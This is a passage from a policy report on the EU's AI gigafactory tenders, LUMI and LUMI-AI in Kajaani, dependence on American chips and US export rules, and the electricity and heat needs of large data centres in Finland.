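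The finances explain the exemption. If public buyers use a tenth of a site, the consortium needs large customers from the start, and hyperscalers are among the few companies that can sign contracts for thousands of chips at once. EuroHPC says hyperscalers can support "early operational readiness and commercial viability", particularly in phase 1. But a site built to reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies could then rent most of its chips to those companies.

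Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) objects to this combination of goals. It describes the scheme as public money serving as guaranteed demand and calls it a risky way to pursue technological sovereignty. Before the tender opened, the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, had raised the issue in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter to EuroHPC's governing board and the Commission. The letter fully supported the gigafactories and their aim of making European firms less dependent on foreign providers. The Forum's members are the customers the sites are meant for, so its concern is harder to dismiss as hostility to the project.

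The first of EuroHPC's two answers is screening. Every site must vet its users, including those who come through an anchor customer, and a public governance body must approve major changes of ownership and any access agreement with a foreign entity that might threaten the EU's interests. This could keep out a hostile user or block a takeover, but it would not change the laws that apply to an approved American cloud company or to the data European customers store with it.

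EuroHPC also answers that dependence on a few large customers should be temporary. Bidders must present a "clear, proportionate and time-bound strategy" for serving more of the European AI sector, but they set the dates and target shares themselves. A winning bidder that has borrowed against a long contract with a hyperscaler may find it expensive to take the capacity back, whatever strategy it submitted.

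The scoring gives bidders a limited incentive to go beyond the minimum. In the first part of the evaluation, technical quality and financial feasibility count for 40 per cent each and potential impact for 20. Sovereignty and other European benefits account for 60 of the 100 impact points, or 12 per cent of the score for this part. A bid needs at least 35 of the 60, and getting all 60 would add only five points out of 100 to the overall quality score. A convincing business plan counts for more, even though some of the technical criteria, such as the security of the supply chain, also cover sovereignty.

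Of the four meanings of sovereignty, the core of a gigafactory would satisfy the legal and operational ones, but the part that an anchor customer rents might not. The gigafactory's owners would be private, under a European lead. A government that bought time there would have a contract and some powers of oversight, while EuroHPC and its partner states decide for themselves how to use LUMI.

The critics' case has limits too, because a hyperscaler that rents space in a European-run site has less power than one that owns the site. If it leaves, or if a government orders it to stop serving European customers, the building, the chips and the trained staff remain. The public buyers' own data would also stay under the stricter rules. How much these protections help depends on whether the operator could survive losing its largest customer. EuroHPC's definition of control mentions commercial dependence,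 so EuroHPC has grounds to reject a coordinator that relies too heavily on one foreign company.

### The bidding so far

*EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026) gave 12 November as the deadline for both lots. EuroHPC JU later moved it to 3 December. On 5 November, it postponed the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027, so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and commit funds. Consortia that had already drafted or submitted a bid in either lot had to enter it again.

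The reason for the second delay matters because EuroHPC accepts a bid only if the host state has promised money in writing. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, the regulation requires that promise before the call opens, although states with unfinished budgets may make a provisional one. Eighteen states had signed the joint procurement agreement around the time of the launch, but three months later some still could not confirm their funds. Guaranteed public demand is supposed to reassure private investors, and these governments were late in providing that guarantee.

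Lot 2 closed on 3 December as planned. Haeck reported that Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain were backing bids for the largest sites when the call opened. Portugal had approved €200 million for a joint bid with Spain, according to the Portuguese Government's *AI Gigafactories boost technological sovereignty with a 200-million investment* (2026). That alone would match the EU's phase 1 payment for a Lot 2 site. Two days after the deadline, the number of bids was still not public.

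### The Nordic-Baltic bid

The bid closest to LUMI comes from AI Gigafactory Northern, a consortium that five companies announced on 16 November. Nokia would supply the network between the sites. Nscale, from Britain, and Verda, from Finland, would provide the platforms for training and running models. The other partners are the telecoms company Telia and Skeleton, an Estonian maker of energy storage. The consortium has chosen sites in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia, and is still looking for one in Sweden. It plans to run all four as a single gigafactory "under European governance", Stan reports.

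The four countries cannot divide a gigafactory of the minimum size equally, because each site would have 25,000 H100-equivalents and at least one must reach 75,000 by phase 2. Four sites of 75,000 would qualify, but they would total three times the Lot 2 minimum without raising the EU's maximum payment. A consortium with 75,000 in Oulu and 10,000 at each of the other three sites would have 105,000, enough for Lot 2. But EuroHPC counts only full-sized sites when it scores a bid's scale, so the three smaller ones would not improve that score. They could still help the bid in other ways, because EuroHPC favours cross-border bids that strengthen several national AI sectors. EuroHPC would also buy computing time at the smaller sites if they were closely linked to the main one and did essential work such as backup, which makes Nokia's network central to the bid.

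Finland's government supported an earlier expression of interest that Nokia coordinated in 2025. Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden have all signed the procurement agreement, which commits them to buying some computing time. For phase 1, they would together need to provide at least €100 million in Lot 1 or €200 million in Lot 2. If they divided this equally, Finland would pay €25 million or €50 million, far less than its €250 million for LUMI's successor, the LUMI AI Factory. The payment would buy Finland hours on the gigafactory rather than a share of the machine.

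CSC is not one of the five partners, but EuroHPC's rules allow it to coordinate a gigafactory because it already hosts a EuroHPC supercomputer on behalf of a member state. Bids can also earn points for plans to connect with AI Factories. With CSC as coordinator, a public body would lead the project while private investors paid for most of it. This would partly meet CSC's demand that strategic roles stay in European hands, although an American anchor customer could still run its own services on the chips it rented.

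## American chips and Nordic electricity

Whoever coordinates the gigafactories will need AI chips and a large, steady supply of electricity, as CSC does in Kajaani. American companies design nearly all the chips. Europe can supply the electricity, and Finland has an advantage in this, but its power stations and grid also serve homes, factories and other data centres.

### Where the parts come from

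Two American companies, HPE and AMD, supplied most of LUMI. European firms have a larger role in its successor, LUMI-AI. The table lists the main suppliers and the country where each is headquartered. It draws on ITPro's *Inside Lumi, one of the world’s greenest supercomputers* for LUMI and on CSC for LUMI-AI.

| Part | LUMI | LUMI-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall system | HPE, United States | Bull, France |
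| AI chips | AMD MI250X, United States | AMD MI430X, United States |
| Conventional processors | AMD EPYC, United States | AMD EPYC, United States |
| Links between nodes | HPE Slingshot, United States | Bull BXI, France, with a further network from Nokia, Finland |
| Storage | HPE ClusterStor, United States | IBM Storage Scale, United States |

France bought Bull from the French IT company Atos on 31 March 2026. Atos (2026) put the price at up to €404 million, including €104 million that depends on later results. That maximum is little more than EuroHPC and its partners will pay for LUMI-AI. Bull had revenue of about €720 million in 2025 and runs Europe's only supercomputer factory, in Angers, according to Bull (2026). It also builds the computers that model France's nuclear deterrent, which, according to The Next Web, helps explain why France would not let it go to a foreign owner.

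The purchase makes one of CSC's suppliers more secure. No foreign company can now buy the business whose engineers will install and maintain LUMI-AI, or the technology that links its nodes, unless France agrees to sell. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, called this "choosing strategic independence".

The independence is mainly France's, though. Finland has replaced an American company with one owned by the French government, which might want Bull to serve French defence first in a shortage. Owning Bull also does not give France any control over AMD. If AMD could not deliver, Bull would have to redesign the machine around another company's chips, and the obvious alternative, Nvidia, is also American.

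### What could stop a machine that is already running

The most direct way for the United States to put pressure on Europe would be to refuse an export licence. That would block the next supercomputer, while LUMI would lose only spare parts and software updates.

Losing software support would damage LUMI gradually. Its AMD chips run on ROCm, a software stack that is open source, unlike Nvidia's CUDA, according to Tom's Hardware's *All-AMD LUMI Becomes Europe's Most Powerful Supercomputer*. CSC could keep its current version and fix faults in the open code itself. Firmware, the low-level code inside chips and circuit boards, would be harder to maintain because usually only the manufacturer can update it. If someone found a serious security flaw there, CSC might have to restrict remote access, which nearly all of LUMI's users rely on.

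Without spare parts, LUMI would gradually lose working nodes. If 3 per cent of its 2,978 GPU nodes failed beyond repair each year, about 2,560 would still work after five years, by which time the machine would be obsolete anyway. CSC could also use parts from failed nodes to keep others running.

Chip prices and delivery times affect only new machines, but they can change without any political decision. AMD and Nvidia have good reason to favour the customers who order the most chips, and EuroHPC is a small customer compared with a hyperscaler. Tom's Hardware reported in 2022 that LUMI arrived in stages because of a worldwide chip shortage.

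None of these measures would stop LUMI overnight, whereas a cloud company can close a customer's account in minutes. This is the strongest practical argument for owning the hardware, even when all the chips are foreign. The machine would decline slowly instead of becoming unavailable at once, and Europe would have several years to find another supplier.

### The American rule that divided LUMI's partners

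The United States has already shown how it might use export licences. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the AI diffusion rule, which placed countries in tiers according to how freely they could buy advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 allies in tier 1 faced no restrictions, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). About 120 countries in tier 2 faced much tighter conditions.

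The rule split the countries that share LUMI. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) reproduces the list of favoured countries, which includes six of the eleven countries in the LUMI consortium: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Czechia, Estonia, Iceland, Poland and Switzerland are not on it. Of LUMI-AI's six partners, Finland, Denmark and Norway are on the list, while Czechia, Estonia and Poland are not.

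CEPA's *Trump Should Support European AI Allies* points out that 17 of the EU's 27 member states were in tier 2. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market".

A shared machine in Finland would have softened the effect. AMD could have shipped its chips to Kajaani freely, and Estonian researchers could have used them from Tartu without importing any. The Nordic-Baltic gigafactory would have had more trouble, because its Finnish and Swedish sites would have been in tier 1 and its Estonian and Latvian sites in tier 2. This is a good argument for pooling computing power, but only while the US government counts the host country among its closest allies.

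BIS never put the scheme fully into practice. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticized how the administration had done this, and Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters that the rule was still legally in effect. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a separate draft rule that would have required US approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). BIS did not formally remove most of the diffusion rule until 19 November.

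EuroHPC therefore signed the LUMI-AI contract when the US government had promised not to apply the rule but had not repealed it. This was a small risk for LUMI-AI because Finland was in tier 1. A buyer in Poland or Estonia would have had to rely on that promise.

According to BIS (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using American chips remotely, in data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

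Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s, or 3 per cent of the smallest gigafactory that EuroHPC will accept in phase 1.

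The rule can also apply to chips already in Europe. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold may need a licence for that change of use, even if it took no part in the original export. American chips stay under the rule when a foreign manufacturer builds them into its own product, so an AMD chip in a Bull cabinet from Angers is as restricted as one in an HPE cabinet.

European researchers and companies can still use such machines, and EuroHPC's screening would probably keep out most of the customers the rule is aimed at. But the rule gives the US government a say in whom a European data centre may serve. BIS cannot switch off a data centre remotely, but those that already serve the targeted customers and continue without a licence risk "future export restrictions". These would especially hurt a gigafactory, which needs new chips to stay competitive.

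### Letters of intent and Pax Silica

The European Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give gigafactory consortia "seamless access to necessary hardware", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The letters follow from the EU's trade deal with the United States. They may help the consortia get chips sooner, but the companies could not supply chips for which the US government refused an export licence.

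On 25 June 2026 the European Commission also signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an initiative led by the US government to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to data centres. The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents international cooperation as contributing to the EU's own technological sovereignty. Finland, Sweden and Greece had already joined individually.

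The declaration is not legally binding. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that the Commission joined on the understanding that a joint statement of August 2025 guaranteed Europe's access to advanced chips. The Commission still planned to ask Washington to confirm that there would be no export restrictions.

Singapore's experience suggests that membership offers limited protection. Agence Europe lists it among the participants in Pax Silica, yet the November rule began requiring a licence for advanced chips going there, as well as to Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and Thailand. BIS cited the risk that chips would be diverted. It exempted qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States, provided that exporters report the sales. An American cloud company in Singapore can therefore get chips more easily than a local competitor. None of the five countries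 is in the EU, and diversion is probably a smaller concern in Finland, but a similar exemption in Europe would favour the American companies that the gigafactories are meant to make Europe less dependent on.

Supporters of the alliance think Europe can accept such risks because the alternative is wasteful. Decode39's *America's new tech doctrine is built around allies* reports that Jacob Helberg, the US official who helped design Pax Silica, argues that countries that try to build every layer of AI at home will spend enormous sums copying existing technology. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* says that Germany, Italy and the Netherlands firmly favoured joining.

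The United States also depends on Europe, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a coherent semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, so neither Finland nor EuroHPC could use this leverage on its own.

France, the loudest critic of Pax Silica, described it as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. In this view, Europe pays for the buildings and lets Washington set the terms for what goes inside them. Private European ownership does not end reliance on American chips. Mistral, a French AI developer, used 3,800 Nvidia chips in its European data centres to train a preview of its Mistral Large 4 model, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica*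 (2026).

Each side is right about a different period. CSC could probably run an installed machine for the rest of its useful life without American help, so the dependence is tolerable for that long. But a gigafactory's investors have to plan for new chips every few years, so their business depends on continued good relations with Washington.

### European processors and the sale of Silo AI

Europe could reduce the risk by designing its own chips. The best-known attempt is Rhea, a processor from the French company SiPearl, which is meant for JUPITER's conventional partition. Rhea is comparable to AMD's EPYC rather than to an AI chip, so it would not replace the most important American part of LUMI-AI. SiPearl also licenses the processor's cores from Arm, a British company with a Japanese majority owner, and, like AMD, relies on TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing.

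The EU is still paying for demonstrations of AI chips. The Chips JU, a European partnership that funds semiconductor research, has a programme with up to about €280 million of public money, in which chip designers will build test racks and computing centres will evaluate them. Designs that earn a quality label can advance to a further stage, while the centres prepare to buy small systems for pilot projects. The first projects start in early 2027, too late for LUMI-AI but perhaps in time for its successor. The EU is also putting €525 million into European chip designers, according to Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026). Under the trade deal, Europe is expected to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips, more than sixty times that amount.

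Public computing can also help create European companies that foreign buyers then acquire. In 2024 AMD bought Silo AI, the Finnish company that had trained Poro on LUMI, for about $665 million, roughly three times LUMI's budget. The purchase gave AMD a team with rare experience of training large models on AMD chips.

Europe kept some of the benefits of Silo AI's work after the company's sale to AMD. Silo AI had published the weights of the Poro model, so anyone can still use it, and its staff could work for AMD without leaving Finland. But AMD, an American chipmaker, now decides what research the company will do. EuroHPC can refuse to sell LUMI, but it cannot block the sale of companies that develop their expertise by using it.

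### Hydropower and heat in Kajaani

Kajaani needs no foreign supplier for its electricity. The town has three hydroelectric plants, according to TechRadar's *A trip to LUMI*, and a cold climate that makes computers easier to cool. It also had an empty paper mill that stopped production in 2008. CSC put LUMI in the mill's old machine hall and poured no new concrete for it, ITPro reports. LUMI-AI won't have this saving because it will go into a new data centre.

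LUMI is efficient for its age. According to the TOP500 list of supercomputers, it drew 7.1 megawatts while performing 380 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or about 53 billion operations per second for each watt. When it opened in 2022, LUMI was third on the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency. By June 2024 it had dropped to twelfth as newer machines overtook it.

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Water carries LUMI's heat away at about 40°C, which is too cool for district heating, so a boiler plant on the same site warms it further before it goes to homes in the town. Before LUMI opened, CSC forecast that its heat would supply about 20 per cent of Kajaani's district heating. If LUMI drew 7.1 megawatts all year, it would produce 62 gigawatt-hours of heat, and the forecast would imply that the town uses around 310 gigawatt-hours a year.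 The town can use less of LUMI's heat than that total suggests, because LUMI produces as much heat in summer as in winter, when homes need more.

CSC says that LUMI-AI will run entirely on renewable energy, as LUMI does. A supplier can support such a claim with guarantees of origin, certificates that a generator receives for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. The certificates show that renewable plants produced as much electricity as the customer used, but not that anyone built a new plant to serve that customer or that a plant was producing when the customer needed power.

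The hydropower in Kajaani was there before LUMI, as ITPro notes, and CSC's purchase did not increase its output. If LUMI had not been built, other customers on the Nordic grid could have used the same electricity. ITPro calls LUMI's energy use carbon neutral, which is a fair description of the contract, but LUMI's effect on emissions depends on which power stations on the grid produced more to meet the extra demand.

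### Enough power for a gigafactory

This is largely an accounting question at LUMI's 7.1 megawatts, but it becomes a physical one at the size of a gigafactory. Tom's Hardware reports that up to 200 megawatts of hydropower are available to the Kajaani site. The table compares LUMI's power with the power EuroHPC requires for computing at each size of gigafactory, assuming all three run at full power all year.

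| Site | Power | Electricity per year | Share of Kajaani's 200 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | 7.1 MW | 62 GWh | 4% |
| Lot 1 gigafactory | 120 MW | 1,051 GWh | 60% |
| Lot 2 gigafactory | 150 MW | 1,314 GWh | 75% |

A consortium could make a stronger claim by paying for new generation. If wind turbines average 35 per cent of their maximum output, meeting a constant load of 120 megawatts would take about 340 megawatts of turbine capacity. The site would still need hydropower or other sources on calm days. Selling the heat would also be harder. If LUMI covers a fifth of Kajaani's heating, a 120-megawatt site would produce more than three times what the whole town needs. Oulu, where the Nordic-Baltic consortium wants to build, has about six times as many people and could use much more of the heat.

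Grid capacity may run out before generating capacity does. Planned data centres in Finland and Denmark far exceed what the two countries' grids can now support, and not all will be built, according to Asianet Newsable's November 2026 report on the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. A European gigafactory there will have to compete with other developers for a grid connection.

Many companies want to run data centres in Finland because they would save a lot on electricity. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to a Commission study cited in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026), but Finland is one of the cheaper places in Europe. At the power use EuroHPC expects, a site with 50,000 H100-equivalents would need 30 to 60 megawatts. At 45 megawatts, a price lower by €50 per megawatt-hour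 would save about €20 million a year, half of what public buyers would pay such a site for computing time in the earlier example.

American companies can also build data centres in the Nordic countries for the cold air and cheap power. Google has run one in Hamina, on Finland's south coast, since 2011, and like LUMI it occupies a former paper mill. These conditions therefore give European operators no advantage over an American competitor on the same grid. They help Europe keep computing on its own soil and under its own laws, but they do not determine who owns it.

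Governments could use electricity policy to favour European owners, as CSC's proposal on tax cuts would. For a site that uses 120 megawatts all year, each cent of tax per kilowatt-hour costs about €10.5 million a year. A hyperscaler could absorb that more easily than a new European consortium, so a general tax rise might hurt the companies that governments want to favour. Where grid capacity is scarce, priority for connections could matter more than tax, because a company cannot run a data centre without a connection.
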